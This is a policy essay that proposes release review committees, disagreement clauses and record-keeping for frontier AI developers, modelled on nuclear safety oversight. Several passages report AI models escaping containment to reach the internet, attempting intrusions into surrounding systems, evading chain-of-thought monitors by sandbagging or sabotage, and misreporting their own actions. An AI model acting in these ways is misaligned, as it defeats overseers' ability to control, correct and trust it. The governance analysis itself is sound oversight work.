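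The 14-day rule is most useful to AI developers when they need to tighten a safeguard quickly. If users discover over a weekend that a phrase gets past a filter, two people should be able to block it immediately. One should know the filter and the other the product. The committee should have approved both people in advance, since AI has no equivalent of the senior operator's licence. A qualified reviewer should examine the block within three days, because a hurried fix can weaken something else.

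If nobody completes the review in time, the system should return to its last approved state, or to a more restrictive one if that state is known to be unsafe. OpenAI uses a similar default for alerts about its models' behaviour. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), staff who receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

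### Reviewing a model in stages

A single review just before launch comes too late. By then the company has spent its money, and staff may have been using the model for weeks. The UK's AI Security Institute warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

OpenAI published an account on November 18, 2026 that divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different safeguards for each. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes these safeguards. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment, and the environments where it trains frontier models no longer connect to the live internet. Once employees start using a model, they can give it access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems.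 OpenAI then depends more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring. Public release adds the risk of misuse by a very large number of strangers.

OpenAI has gone further for training, writing in September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out that these guidelines cover only this kind of training, not internal or external deployment. A committee that adopted them would still need its own rules for both kinds of deployment.

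A release review committee could use the same three stages and hold a review before each one. The table proposes what it should ask.

| Before the developer | The committee asks | New evidence at this point |
|---|---|---|
| Continues a frontier training run | Could the model get out, and is training rewarding bad behaviour? | Tests of earlier versions and attempts to break the containment |
| Deploys the model internally | Would staff notice and stop a harmful action in time? | Alignment tests, monitoring trials and a list of permissions |
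| Releases it to the public | Would the safeguards hold against determined strangers? | Safeguard tests and experience from internal use |

When a model is reviewed in stages, members who have approved it twice may find it awkward to object the third time, even though the model and the setting in which it is used have changed. They should treat each approval as limited to the stage it covered. A safety case that depends on 2,000 trained employees using the model on monitored computers provides very little evidence about its safety when the public uses it.

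### What the committee reads

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which the developer writes the safety case, someone else reviews it, and the decision-makers then receive it. The case has four parts: the safety objectives, the argument that the system meets them, the evidence for that argument, and the scope within which it holds. The reader should assume the system is unsafe unless the argument is convincing.

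One illustrative case treats a risk as unacceptable if the system has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Nobody can measure a probability that small by testing a model, so the committee would mostly be judging the reasoning that connects test results to the number.

Members should read the safety case and the results and objections it draws on, because the people who write the case usually want the release to go ahead. The authors and deadlines below are a proposal.

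| Document | Who writes it | When members receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability results | The evaluation team | Five working days before the meeting |
| Safeguard tests | Testers who did not build the safeguards | Five working days before |
| Safety case | The manager responsible for the release, who signs it | Five working days before |
| Known gaps | Each team that supplied evidence | Five working days before |
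| Dissenting notes | Any employee who worked on the model | Up to the day before |
| Outside evaluators' findings | The evaluators, without editing by the company | Five working days before, with later findings added |

The list of known gaps should be specific. It might record that the team tested a filter only in English, or ran out of time for the longest hacking tasks. It should also report signs that the model recognised when it was being tested, because good behaviour is then weaker evidence. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI recommends tracking these signs and setting thresholds that block further progress.

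Dissenting notes go straight to the committee's secretary so that the release manager can't soften them. According to thezvi, OpenAI's September guidelines also include dissents, in the form of pre-mortems. In a pre-mortem, the writer imagines that the project has already gone badly wrong and explains how it happened. This can be easier for a junior employee than writing that the boss's plan is unsafe.

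The committee also needs to know how earlier models have behaved in use. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents among the sources for its risk assessments. The operations member could supply a page on each for the known-gaps document.

Findings from outside evaluators are the hardest to get in time for a decision. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber within about four months. At that pace, a thorough outside report will often describe a model that already has a successor. The committee should ask evaluators for short interim notes before each decision, including a list of the questions they haven't yet answered.

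The committee should also get the complete versions of Apollo's reports, since its members have accepted a duty of confidentiality. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from the public versions, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions.

Critics argue that safety cases can create false confidence because good ones are very hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this and note that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, although most practitioners think it does. Long (2026), a doctoral researcher, raises a further doubt in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*. Engineers normally begin by defining the system's boundary and operating conditions, and they usually concentrate on harm from intended use. It isn't clear how to define these for a very capable AI system, and a release review also has to consider deliberate misuse.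 These problems justify asking one committee member to argue against every safety case, but they are weak reasons to do without safety cases. A committee that had only test scores would still have to judge from them whether the model was safe, and nobody could check its reasoning.

Five working days is enough for about 12 hours of reading alongside another job. This should be a written minimum, because reading time is the easiest part of a review to cut when a launch is late. When OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, The Decoder mentioned recent reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. If a team changes a key result after sending it to reviewers, the five days should start again.

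The committee should also have to give its advice within ten working days of receiving a complete package, even if the advice is that the evidence doesn't support a decision.

### The hours in an illustrative quarter

In the quarter with 60 changes, single reviewers handled 12 and the full committee handled 3. Suppose a single review takes 4 hours, and a full review takes each of five members 20 hours. The 20 hours are the two working days estimated earlier for reading and discussion, plus 4 hours to question the authors and check the written advice.

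| | Expected quarter | Full reviews triple |
|---|---|---|
| Single reviews | 12 × 4 = 48 hours | 12 × 4 = 48 hours |
| Full reviews | 3 × 5 × 20 = 300 hours | 9 × 5 × 20 = 900 hours |
| Total | 348 hours | 948 hours |
| A member who attends every full review | 60 hours | 180 hours |

The expected total is about two-thirds of one full-time job, not counting the work of running the tests and writing the documents. If full reviews triple, the total is still less than two full-time jobs. Money is unlikely to be the problem, but the members' time may well be. An outside member who works one day a week has about 104 hours in a quarter, enough for five full reviews but not nine.

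Nine reviews with five members each make 45 places to fill. If the committee's nine members shared the work evenly, each would do five reviews, or 100 hours, which only just fits. But the work won't spread evenly. Reviews of a run of models with dangerous biological abilities would all need the biologist or an alternate with the same expertise, and one long illness would disrupt the whole schedule.

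Under this pressure the company might try to keep within the original 300 hours. Each member would then have less than 7 hours for a review, and a half-day discussion would leave less than 3 of those hours to read the package. The committee would still produce nine pieces of advice, on time and in the right format, so an outsider might not notice that members had less time for each review.

It would be better to appoint more members or reduce the number of full reviews. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues reduces them by allowing in advance for a year of expected improvements in prompting and supporting software, and for a certain amount of further training. The developer must prepare a new case only when the model exceeds these allowances. A committee could likewise approve an agent for up to ten named tools after seeing tests with all ten, and let a single reviewer confirm each addition.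 This requires more testing at the start, and the developer has to know roughly how the product will develop. A developer that can neither appoint more members nor reduce the number of full reviews will have to make fewer major changes in the quarter.

### The cost of waiting and the cost of stopping late

The most serious objection to these reviews is that competitors don't wait. A full review adds about seven working days if the documents are ready when testing ends: five for reading, one for the meeting and one for the written advice. This delay can be expensive. ETV Bharat reported that OpenAI's annual revenue grew from $24 billion at the end of 2025 to about $40 billion in August 2026, and that much of the growth followed the release of GPT-5.6. If a new model adds $8 billion a year in revenue, each week of delay costs about $150 million. By comparison, the committee's 348 hours would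 cost $174,000 at $500 an hour.

A developer should therefore be willing to spend a lot of reviewers' time to save a few days. It can pay for more members and alternates, give them draft documents while the model is still training, and book the meeting before testing ends. Engineers can prepare the launch while the committee reads.

Stopping late also causes costs and delays. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security reported that meeting the new security standards had caused significant costs and delays to frontier research. On September 20, a model in training used a gap in OpenAI's network settings to reach the internet. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家.

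A review committee probably could not have saved all 25 days. Before the Hugging Face incident, a committee that examined risky tests might have asked how OpenAI was isolating its agents, but it probably would not have found the faulty network setting, which was a job for security engineers. A day of pause also isn't directly comparable to a day of review, because a pause can leave researchers and computers idle, while much other work can continue during a review.

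GPT-6.1 Astra is a better test of the argument for early reviews. OpenAI's tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to go ahead without permission. According to thezvi, the company hoped to keep training the same base model for later versions. Cancelling the release therefore wasted some of the latest training, but not all the work. If a review had found the same faults earlier in that training, OpenAI would have lost less. If customers had found them, it might have had to withdraw a product that businesses already relied on.

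Legal costs may also follow. ITPro reported that California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general describes as 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. He accuses the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. A court may reject that claim, but a developer facing it would be in a stronger position if it could prove that qualified people had enough time to object before each release.

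Careful review still puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI says that its safety cases slow down releases. It has also proposed shared capability thresholds, partly so that careful companies aren't worse off commercially, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Until competitors accept something similar, a developer with a serious committee will sometimes launch after them. It can at least avoid adding to the pressure by waiting for the committee's advice before announcing a launch date.

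## Authority, reporting line and disagreement

A chief executive who waits for the committee's advice can still ignore it. A nuclear plant manager can too, because the plant's committees usually only advise. But nuclear rules make it hard for the manager to ignore that advice quietly, and they give other people the power to stop work.

### Where the committee's advice gets its force

When the onsite committee at Constellation Energy Nuclear Group disagreed with the plant manager, it had 24 hours to notify the site vice president and the offsite board's chair in writing. The plant manager still made the decision and did not have to wait for either to reply.

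The committee sends this notice itself, so a manager can't suppress it by putting it off. A manager who is sure the committee is wrong can go ahead, but will probably have to explain the decision to the site vice president soon afterwards. That gives managers a good reason to listen to the committee, and it doesn't delay the plant.

The rule works better for installing a pump than for releasing a model's weights. Installation takes a while, and the site vice president can order the pump removed afterward. A developer can publish weights in an afternoon, before anyone has read the notice, and cannot recall the copies other people have downloaded.

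Quality assurance staff had a separate route for disputes with other departments. The site's quality assurance manager first tried to settle the matter with the organisation doing the work. If that failed, the dispute climbed through four levels until someone resolved it:

1. the site's quality assurance manager and the site manager responsible for the work;
2. the company-wide quality assurance manager and the site vice president;
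3. the chief nuclear officer;
4. the chief executive.

The company set no deadlines for these steps. It needed them less because quality assurance staff could stop unsatisfactory work during a dispute. Once work stops, the people with a schedule to meet have the most reason to settle the dispute.

A reactor operator also had the authority to shut down the reactor if its safety was in jeopardy, and employees could halt their own work if continuing might create an unsafe condition. Outside the company, the NRC could refuse a licence amendment. The committees could be advisory partly because so many other people had the power to say no. A developer that copies only the committees leaves out the people who had that power.

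### The British rule

In Britain, a company with a nuclear site licence must tell the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which issues the licence, if it rejects its safety committee's advice. This requirement is part of Licence Condition 13, one of the standard licence conditions. ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide*, updated in March 2026, reproduces the condition in full.

The company must appoint at least seven people to its nuclear safety committee, including at least one who is independent of its operations. At least five members must attend each meeting, and one of them must be independent. The company sends ONR the name, qualifications and experience of each person it appoints, and ONR can have a member removed by objecting to the appointment.

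Within 14 days of a meeting, the company must send ONR a full and accurate record of what members discussed and advised. If it intends to reject advice "in whole or in part", it must notify ONR as soon as practicable and give its reasons. The duty begins when the company intends to reject the advice, so ONR should often hear about a dispute early enough to affect the outcome.

The British rule also requires a member from outside the company, which the American rules leave optional. Under ONR's guidance, members count as independent only if they get no benefit from the company other than committee fees, which rules out employees, directors, contractors and consultants. Internal members may send deputies, but deputies don't count towards the quorum.

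ONR is firm that the committee should only advise. The company shouldn't require it to agree, endorse or approve anything, because that could undermine its advisory role. The committee can still advise that a safety submission is inadequate and recommend that managers reject it. Managers who don't follow the advice must record their reasons in the minutes of their own meeting and share them with the committee's chair, who should pass them on to the members.

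The definition of advice may leave a loophole. ONR uses the word only for points that, if ignored, could have a significant adverse effect on nuclear safety or put the company in breach of its licence. The company may reject lesser points without telling ONR. This spares ONR from handling minor points, but it also lets a manager avoid a notice by persuading the committee to call its objection a "point for consideration".

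The company can't loosen these arrangements alone. According to ONR (2026), the company building Hinkley Point C had to seek ONR's approval for the committee's amended terms of reference and for its procedure for urgent proposals. Companies may use that procedure only for genuine safety matters and not for commercial convenience.

| | Constellation Energy Nuclear Group's onsite committee | Constellation Energy Nuclear Group's quality assurance staff | Licence Condition 13 |
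|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports the dispute | The committee | The site's quality assurance manager | The company |
| Deadline | 24 hours | None | As soon as practicable |
| Who hears of it | Site vice president and offsite board's chair | Successive managers, up to the chief executive | ONR |
| Who decides | The plant manager | Whichever level settles it | The company |
| Can the reviewers stop work meanwhile? | No | Yes | No |

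### Reporting past the chief executive

Jonas Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) proposes separate reporting lines for AI developers, adapting a model that companies in other industries use to organise risk management. The people who build and sell the product are the first line and manage its risks day to day. Risk and compliance specialists are the second line, and support and challenge the first. Internal auditors are the third, and report to the directors so that managers can't filter their findings.

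A release review committee that advises the chief executive belongs in the second line. It can challenge the heads of training and product effectively because the chief executive can overrule them, but it can do much less if the chief executive wants to release a model against its advice.

Constellation Energy Nuclear Group's rules don't solve this problem. The offsite board advised the chief nuclear officer, and the chief executive had the final say in quality assurance disputes. This may be adequate for a dispute over a pump, since a chief executive several levels up is unlikely to care much which one the plant installs. But at an AI developer, the chief executive may have promised the new model to investors, so the reporting line has to go one level further, to the directors. In Britain, ONR expects a clear line from the committee's chair to either the board or senior management.

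### Advice, notice or veto

A developer could make its committee purely advisory, which is roughly how OpenAI's published rules treat the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations on releases. This keeps decisions quick and leaves one person answerable for them. Reviewers may also be franker if raising a doubt doesn't automatically block a launch. The main weakness is that the chief executive can reject the advice without anyone else finding out, so if the release does harm, the directors can truthfully say they weren't told.

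Requiring a developer to notify the directors when the committee's advice is rejected makes the rejection visible but doesn't change who decides. The directors may still do nothing, because they are busy, lack the expertise, or trust the chief executive more than a committee they rarely meet. Notice is also of little use if it arrives after the release. The directors need time to act, so a developer needs a waiting period between notice and release, which the American 24-hour rule lacks.

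A veto deals with both problems, since the release can't go ahead until the committee agrees. The argument for it is strongest where nobody can undo the decision, as with open weights. Another argument is that a chief executive under commercial pressure is poorly placed to judge whether a risk is worth taking.

The standard objection to giving the committee a veto is that it lets managers shed responsibility. If the head of product expects the committee to stop a dangerous release, she may check less carefully herself, and after an accident she can point out that the committee approved it. A veto also means that everyone with a deadline needs the committee's consent, so its members may spend their meetings negotiating conditions instead of explaining what worries them.

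Giving a committee the power to refuse a release doesn't have to relieve the chief executive of responsibility. The NRC can refuse a licence amendment, but the company is still primarily responsible for safety when the NRC approves one. An AI developer could adopt the same principle. The committee's refusal would stop a release, but if the committee agreed, the chief executive could still decide against it. To go ahead, the chief executive would have to sign a separate statement that the release was safe enough.

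This reply holds in principle, but it is weaker for a committee inside the company than for the NRC. A company doesn't choose or pay the NRC's commissioners, but it can decline to renew the terms of its own committee members if they block its launches. A chief executive also has more reason to appoint agreeable people to a committee that will have a veto.

| Design | Who is accountable if the committee objected and the release did harm | Who is accountable if the committee agreed |
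|---|---|---|
| Advice only | The chief executive, if a record of the advice survives | The chief executive |
| Advice with notice to the directors | The chief executive, and the directors who allowed the release | The chief executive |
| Veto | Whoever got around the veto | The chief executive and the committee, who may blame each other |

The second design is the best starting point for most developers, provided the release waits while the directors consider the notice. An irreversible release should require consent from someone other than the chief executive. The directors should hold that power because they can already overrule the chief executive, who would find them harder to replace than the members of an internal committee.

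### What OpenAI has disclosed about Astra

OpenAI's decisions about Astra in 2026 show how much outsiders can learn about a release when the reviewers only advise. OpenAI made its first announcement on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), after concluding the night before that it couldn't rule out Critical ability in cyberattacks. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal.

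OpenAI based this conclusion on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including during training. It was sensible to act before it was certain, because a model with these abilities could do damage while the company was still confirming them.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI made the next two decisions under the existing Preparedness Framework while it was rewriting the framework.

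On September 1, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. The model had scored 100% on a public test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI also tried it on 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did well again. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for release. In tests with prompts designed to defeat its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model. OpenAI also ran a test based on the Hugging Face attack to see whether a model given very hard tasks would try to break into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

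Astra was several weeks late by then. A spokesperson attributed the delay partly to the pause after the Hugging Face attack and partly to the extra time the company had taken to make the launch safe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*).

OpenAI released Astra on September 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described the model as better aligned than its predecessor but harder to monitor. Monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working, and Astra was better at controlling what it wrote there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The company noted that these findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring.

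Reasonable reviewers could disagree about such a release. One might give more weight to the improved behaviour, and another might object that the evidence for good behaviour is worth less if the model can hide what it is doing. OpenAI did not mention the Safety Advisory Group, the chief executive or the Safety and Security Committee in any of the three posts. It presented its conclusions as what "we" believe and did not disclose what the advisory group recommended, whether any member dissented, who accepted the remaining risk, or whether the directors saw the evidence before the launch.

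Under the 2025 framework, the group should have reviewed the reports on Astra, and the chief executive or a designee should have made the decision. That is probably what happened. Amelia Glaese, a vice president overseeing safety work, and Saachi Jain, who oversees safety at the company, presented the designation to reporters, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*, but that doesn't show that they made the decision.

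The directors' role is equally unclear. OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee in 2024 to make recommendations to the full board on "critical safety and security decisions". The OpenAI Foundation now says the committee governs safety and security practices across OpenAI. The first release of a model at the Critical level would seem to fit both descriptions.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

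OpenAI announced on September 28 that it was cancelling the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. In some internal tests, the model didn't accurately report what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users about its work.

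CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also describes the cancellation as OpenAI's own choice. As with Astra, these accounts don't identify who made the decision or mention any advice from the Safety Advisory Group or involvement by the directors. The group may have advised against release and persuaded the chief executive, or the safety staff may have withdrawn the model before that stage.

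The case shows that a company can cancel an important launch without giving its reviewers a veto. But it is weak evidence that advice alone is enough, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the chief executive ever wanted to ship the model. The company was also under heavy public scrutiny that month, which gave it another reason to be careful.

Six days after Astra's release, Christiano wrote that people should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can verify that OpenAI released one model and withheld the next, but not whether its review process affected either decision.

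### A model disagreement clause

The following clause is a proposal for a developer with a release review committee and a board safety committee (directors who oversee safety decisions). It takes the 24-hour notice from Constellation Energy Nuclear Group, and it takes from Licence Condition 13 the duty to act on an intention to reject "any part" of the advice. The waiting period comes from neither source.

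1. A disagreement exists if the person deciding on a release, or on any other step under review, intends to reject any part of the committee's advice or to act without it. It also exists if two or more voting members object in writing to advice in favour of the step.
2. Before acting, the decision-maker gives the committee's chair a signed statement of which advice or objections they reject, and why.
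3. Within 24 hours of learning of the disagreement, the chair sends the advice, the objections and any signed statement to the chief executive and every member of the board safety committee. If the chair fails to do so, any member may.
4. The step waits while the board safety committee hears both sides. Within five working days of the notice, it must allow the step, attach conditions or refuse.
5. If the board safety committee misses the deadline, the chief executive may personally approve a step that the company can reverse. A step that the company can't reverse, or that involves a model at the highest capability threshold, always needs the board safety committee's consent.
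6. Nobody has to wait before stopping a job, tightening a safeguard or withdrawing a model. Commercial urgency never shortens the procedure.
7. The board safety committee sends its answer and reasons to every member of the release review committee within 24 hours. Only the full board may change this clause.

The fifth paragraph is a compromise. Absent directors could block any release if silence always meant refusal, but if it always meant consent, a chief executive could get an irreversible release through by scheduling it for a week when the directors were away.

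### A chief executive who wants to ship

Suppose the committee reviews a coding agent on a Monday and votes four to one against releasing it. The system that monitors the agent misses too many harmful actions, and the committee wants three more weeks of work. A competitor is launching a similar product on Thursday. The chief executive wants to launch on Wednesday, and estimates that each week of delay will cost $150 million.

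| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday, 5 p.m. | The chief executive signs a statement: the monitor is good enough, and a three-week delay would cost $450 million |
| Tuesday, 5 p.m. | The chair's deadline for sending the notice |
| Wednesday | The launch doesn't take place |
| Following Tuesday, 5 p.m. | The directors' deadline |

At worst, the clause delays the launch by six days, which costs about $130 million by the chief executive's estimate, so the directors should meet sooner if they can. They might agree with the chief executive that the committee is being too cautious. They might also find a solution that neither side proposed, such as launching an agent that must ask the user before changing any file.

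The clause counts acting without the committee's advice as a disagreement, so a chief executive could not avoid it by deciding before the committee has met. OpenAI's leadership, by contrast, can act without its advisory group. The clause also covers any step under review, so a launch described as a preview for 200 customers would still have to wait.

Pressure on the committee itself is harder to guard against. The chief executive could telephone the four objectors on Monday afternoon until three agreed to support a release "with enhanced monitoring". No majority would then oppose the launch, and the one remaining objector couldn't trigger a notice alone. A developer could lower the threshold to a single objection, but the directors would then hear about many minor quarrels and might stop reading the notices carefully. With a threshold of two, the chief executive has to win over at least three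 of the four, and a record of the original vote would make their sudden change of mind look odd.

The committee, too, could abuse the procedure. If it objected to every release out of habit, and the company made six major releases a year, a six-day delay each time would total 36 days a year. But the directors would notice the pattern, because they would have to deal with every case. They could then ask whether the releases were dangerous enough to justify the objections or whether the committee needed different members.

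The clause is weakest when the directors defer to the chief executive. In the coding agent's case, they could let the deadline pass, and the chief executive could launch the following Tuesday evening. The signed statement and the notice would make it difficult for the chief executive or the directors to claim later that they hadn't known about the faulty monitor, but they wouldn't stop the launch. At a British nuclear plant, the notice would by then be with ONR, which has its own legal powers and doesn't answer to the company's directors.

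## Records and outside inspection without a licensing regulator

The British regulator, ONR, can act on a dispute at a plant because the company has to send it the committee's record. In the United States, Constellation Energy Nuclear Group was not required to send its committees' minutes to the regulator, the NRC. But it had to write them and keep them for decades, and federal inspectors based at the plant could ask to read them at any time. An AI developer can write and keep minutes on its own, but it has to find a substitute for the inspectors.

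### What the minutes contain and how long they last

The onsite committee kept written minutes of every meeting, recording whether it recommended approving a change and whether the change needed a licence amendment. It also had to assign, track and resolve its open items, the questions and tasks left over from a meeting. Without that rule, a committee could approve a pump subject to a further test and never find out whether anyone ran the test.

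The rules required the offsite board to document its decisions and recommendations and to list every document it had reviewed. The section on the onsite committee does not require such a list. It is tedious to compile but very useful after an accident. If a March report warned about a valve and the board discussed the valve in April, the list shows whether the members had seen the warning.

The onsite committee's minutes went to the plant manager, the site vice president and the chair of the offsite board, so the offsite board learned what the committee was approving. The board's minutes went promptly to the managers responsible for the work it had reviewed, who could fix any problems it raised.

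The company kept both sets of minutes for "lifetime". Some other records had much shorter lives:

| Record | How long the company kept it |
|---|---|
| Minutes of the onsite committee and offsite board | Lifetime |
| Evaluations of changes and tests under 10 CFR 50.59 | Lifetime |
| Reactor tests and experiments | Lifetime |
| Events reported to the NRC | 5 years |
| Changes to procedures that the technical specifications require | 5 years |
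| Logs of major maintenance on safety equipment | 5 years, with an exception for spent fuel storage |

The record of a committee's discussion of a mishap could therefore outlast the company's copy of the report on it. That makes sense if the committee's records are meant to help someone decades later understand why the plant is the way it is.

The company also had rules to protect records from loss. A department that didn't hand its records to the records office within 30 days had to make a duplicate file or store the records with a specified level of fire protection. A duplicate file needed an index, rules on who could open it, and a way to account for anything taken out. At Calvert Cliffs, the walls of the records vault were built to withstand two hours of fire.

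An AI model has no obvious lifetime, since a developer can store the weights indefinitely and run the model again years later. A reasonable rule would be to keep the minutes, which take up little storage space, for as long as the developer can run the model and for ten years after that. If the developer has published the weights, it should keep the minutes permanently, because it will never know when the last copy is gone.

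Deletion and quiet editing are greater risks to digital minutes than fire. The developer should keep a second copy where nobody in management can alter it, such as with an outside auditor. It should also prevent its own models from reading the minutes, because they may well describe the harmful actions that the monitor misses.

### The inspector's right to read them

Under 10 CFR 50.70, every licence holder must let the NRC inspect its records, premises and activities related to the licence, as needed to carry out the laws the agency enforces. A nuclear company therefore can't refuse when an inspector asks for its safety review committee's minutes. The power is long-standing, and the wording on records in the NRC's *Inspections* (2014) is the same as in the copy FindLaw published as current in January 2025.

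The rest of the regulation covers practical ways a company might make inspection difficult. The company has to provide rent-free office space at the site, with heating, power and enough privacy that nobody can watch or overhear the inspector. The suggested size for a single-reactor site is 250 square feet. Resident inspectors, who are assigned to one site, get "immediate unfettered access" equivalent to that of regular plant employees once they have shown identification and complied with security and radiation controls. Staff may not tell each other that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

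An on-site inspector who hears informally that a pump keeps failing can read what the committee said when it approved the pump. Someone who can only request records in writing has to know enough to ask for the right ones. For AI, this difference matters more than the legal wording, because outsiders know very little about what happens inside a developer before a release.

### Who can weaken the committee's rules

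The value of a committee's records depends on the rule that requires them. Nuclear companies have kept their committee rules in two places, one of which is the technical specifications. A company needs a licence amendment from the NRC to change any rule there, even to add a seventh member to a committee of six.

Constellation Energy Nuclear Group kept its rules in its quality assurance program instead. Company managers reviewed revisions to the program and the chief nuclear officer approved them, but 10 CFR 50.54(a) limited what they could approve on their own. The rule lets a company change an accepted program without the NRC's prior approval if the change "does not reduce the commitments" that the agency accepted. A change that does reduce them needs approval before it takes effect, according to an industry petition to the NRC in the 1990s.

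Under the rule, a company can strengthen its onsite committee without asking anyone, for example by adding members or meeting every fortnight instead of every month. It would have to apply to weaken the committee, such as by meeting once a quarter or no longer sending minutes to the offsite board's chair, and this makes such changes slower. The rule is sensible for any organisation that will be tempted to weaken its reviewers when they become inconvenient.

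Deciding what counts as a reduction is the hard part. A 1999 NRC amendment listed six kinds of change that don't count, including replacing specific job titles with generic ones and reorganising departments in ways that preserve the authority and independence of quality assurance staff. The amendment drew no significant adverse comments, so it took effect that April. A developer would need a similar list to avoid disputes over whether minor changes, such as a new job title, weaken the committee.

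Under Part 53, a newer set of rules for licensing reactors, a change submitted to the NRC for approval counts as accepted when the NRC writes to say so or after 60 days, whichever comes first. The change is therefore accepted even if the NRC is too busy to answer. For programs that cover siting and construction, the company must also send the NRC, within 90 days, any changes that don't reduce its commitments.

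The NRC may soon change some of the surrounding rules. Its proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would give applicants who meet certain conditions the option of using a shorter set of quality assurance criteria. The agency estimates that the whole package would save it and the industry $1.86 billion. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reported that the changes would apply to existing plants as well as new applicants. The changes were probably still pending in October, because ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* described a rule on a different subject, finalised that month, as the first major reactor change completed under the same executive order.

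An AI developer's safety framework has less protection than either kind of nuclear rule. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, a large developer can make a material change to its published framework, including one that weakens its review, and then has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

A developer can write a stricter rule for itself. Changes that strengthen the committee would take effect at once, but changes that reduce its membership, triggers, attendance, records or powers would need the board safety committee's consent and would take effect 30 days after the company published them. The external auditor would review all changes once a year, including those that managers had labelled as improvements. Constellation Energy Nuclear Group also had each site keep a document showing how its detailed procedures carried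 out the quality program, so that nobody would accidentally drop a requirement when rewriting a procedure. A developer that rewrites its internal guidance every few months needs such a document even more.

### What the law let outsiders read in December 2026

No official in Europe or the United States has a general right to enter and inspect an AI developer's offices to find out what a release review committee advised about a model. The European Commission comes closest to having the power to obtain the committee's minutes.

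The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office supervises these developers. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation that the act requires and any other information it needs to judge compliance. It could probably demand the minutes of a release review if the developer relied on the review to show that it had assessed the risks. Under Article 92, the Commission can also evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary.

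These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission can enforce them only from August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for withholding documents or supplying misleading ones. For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, the maximum would be $1.2 billion.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission must request information in writing, state the purpose of the request and specify what it wants. An official who doesn't know about a dispute over a monitor is unlikely to ask for the minutes of the meeting where it was discussed. The Code of Practice helps somewhat, because developers that sign it send the AI Office a safety report on each covered model and must keep the supporting documentation for at least ten years after putting the model on the market. An official who finds a gap in the report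 will know what to request next. The code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign it must still comply with the act.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The act doesn't require an outside audit or give anyone the right to inspect a committee's files. It does protect employees who report certain dangers, so officials might first learn of a troubling committee meeting from an employee who attended.

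New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it gave no one a right to read developers' records in December 2026. It will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the largest developers.

Some state bills concern auditors more directly. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have set up a system for AI auditors to enrol with the state. Both bills mainly addressed who may audit a developer, rather than what the auditor may read. A developer should check the current text of both, and of Illinois's SB 315, before choosing an auditor.

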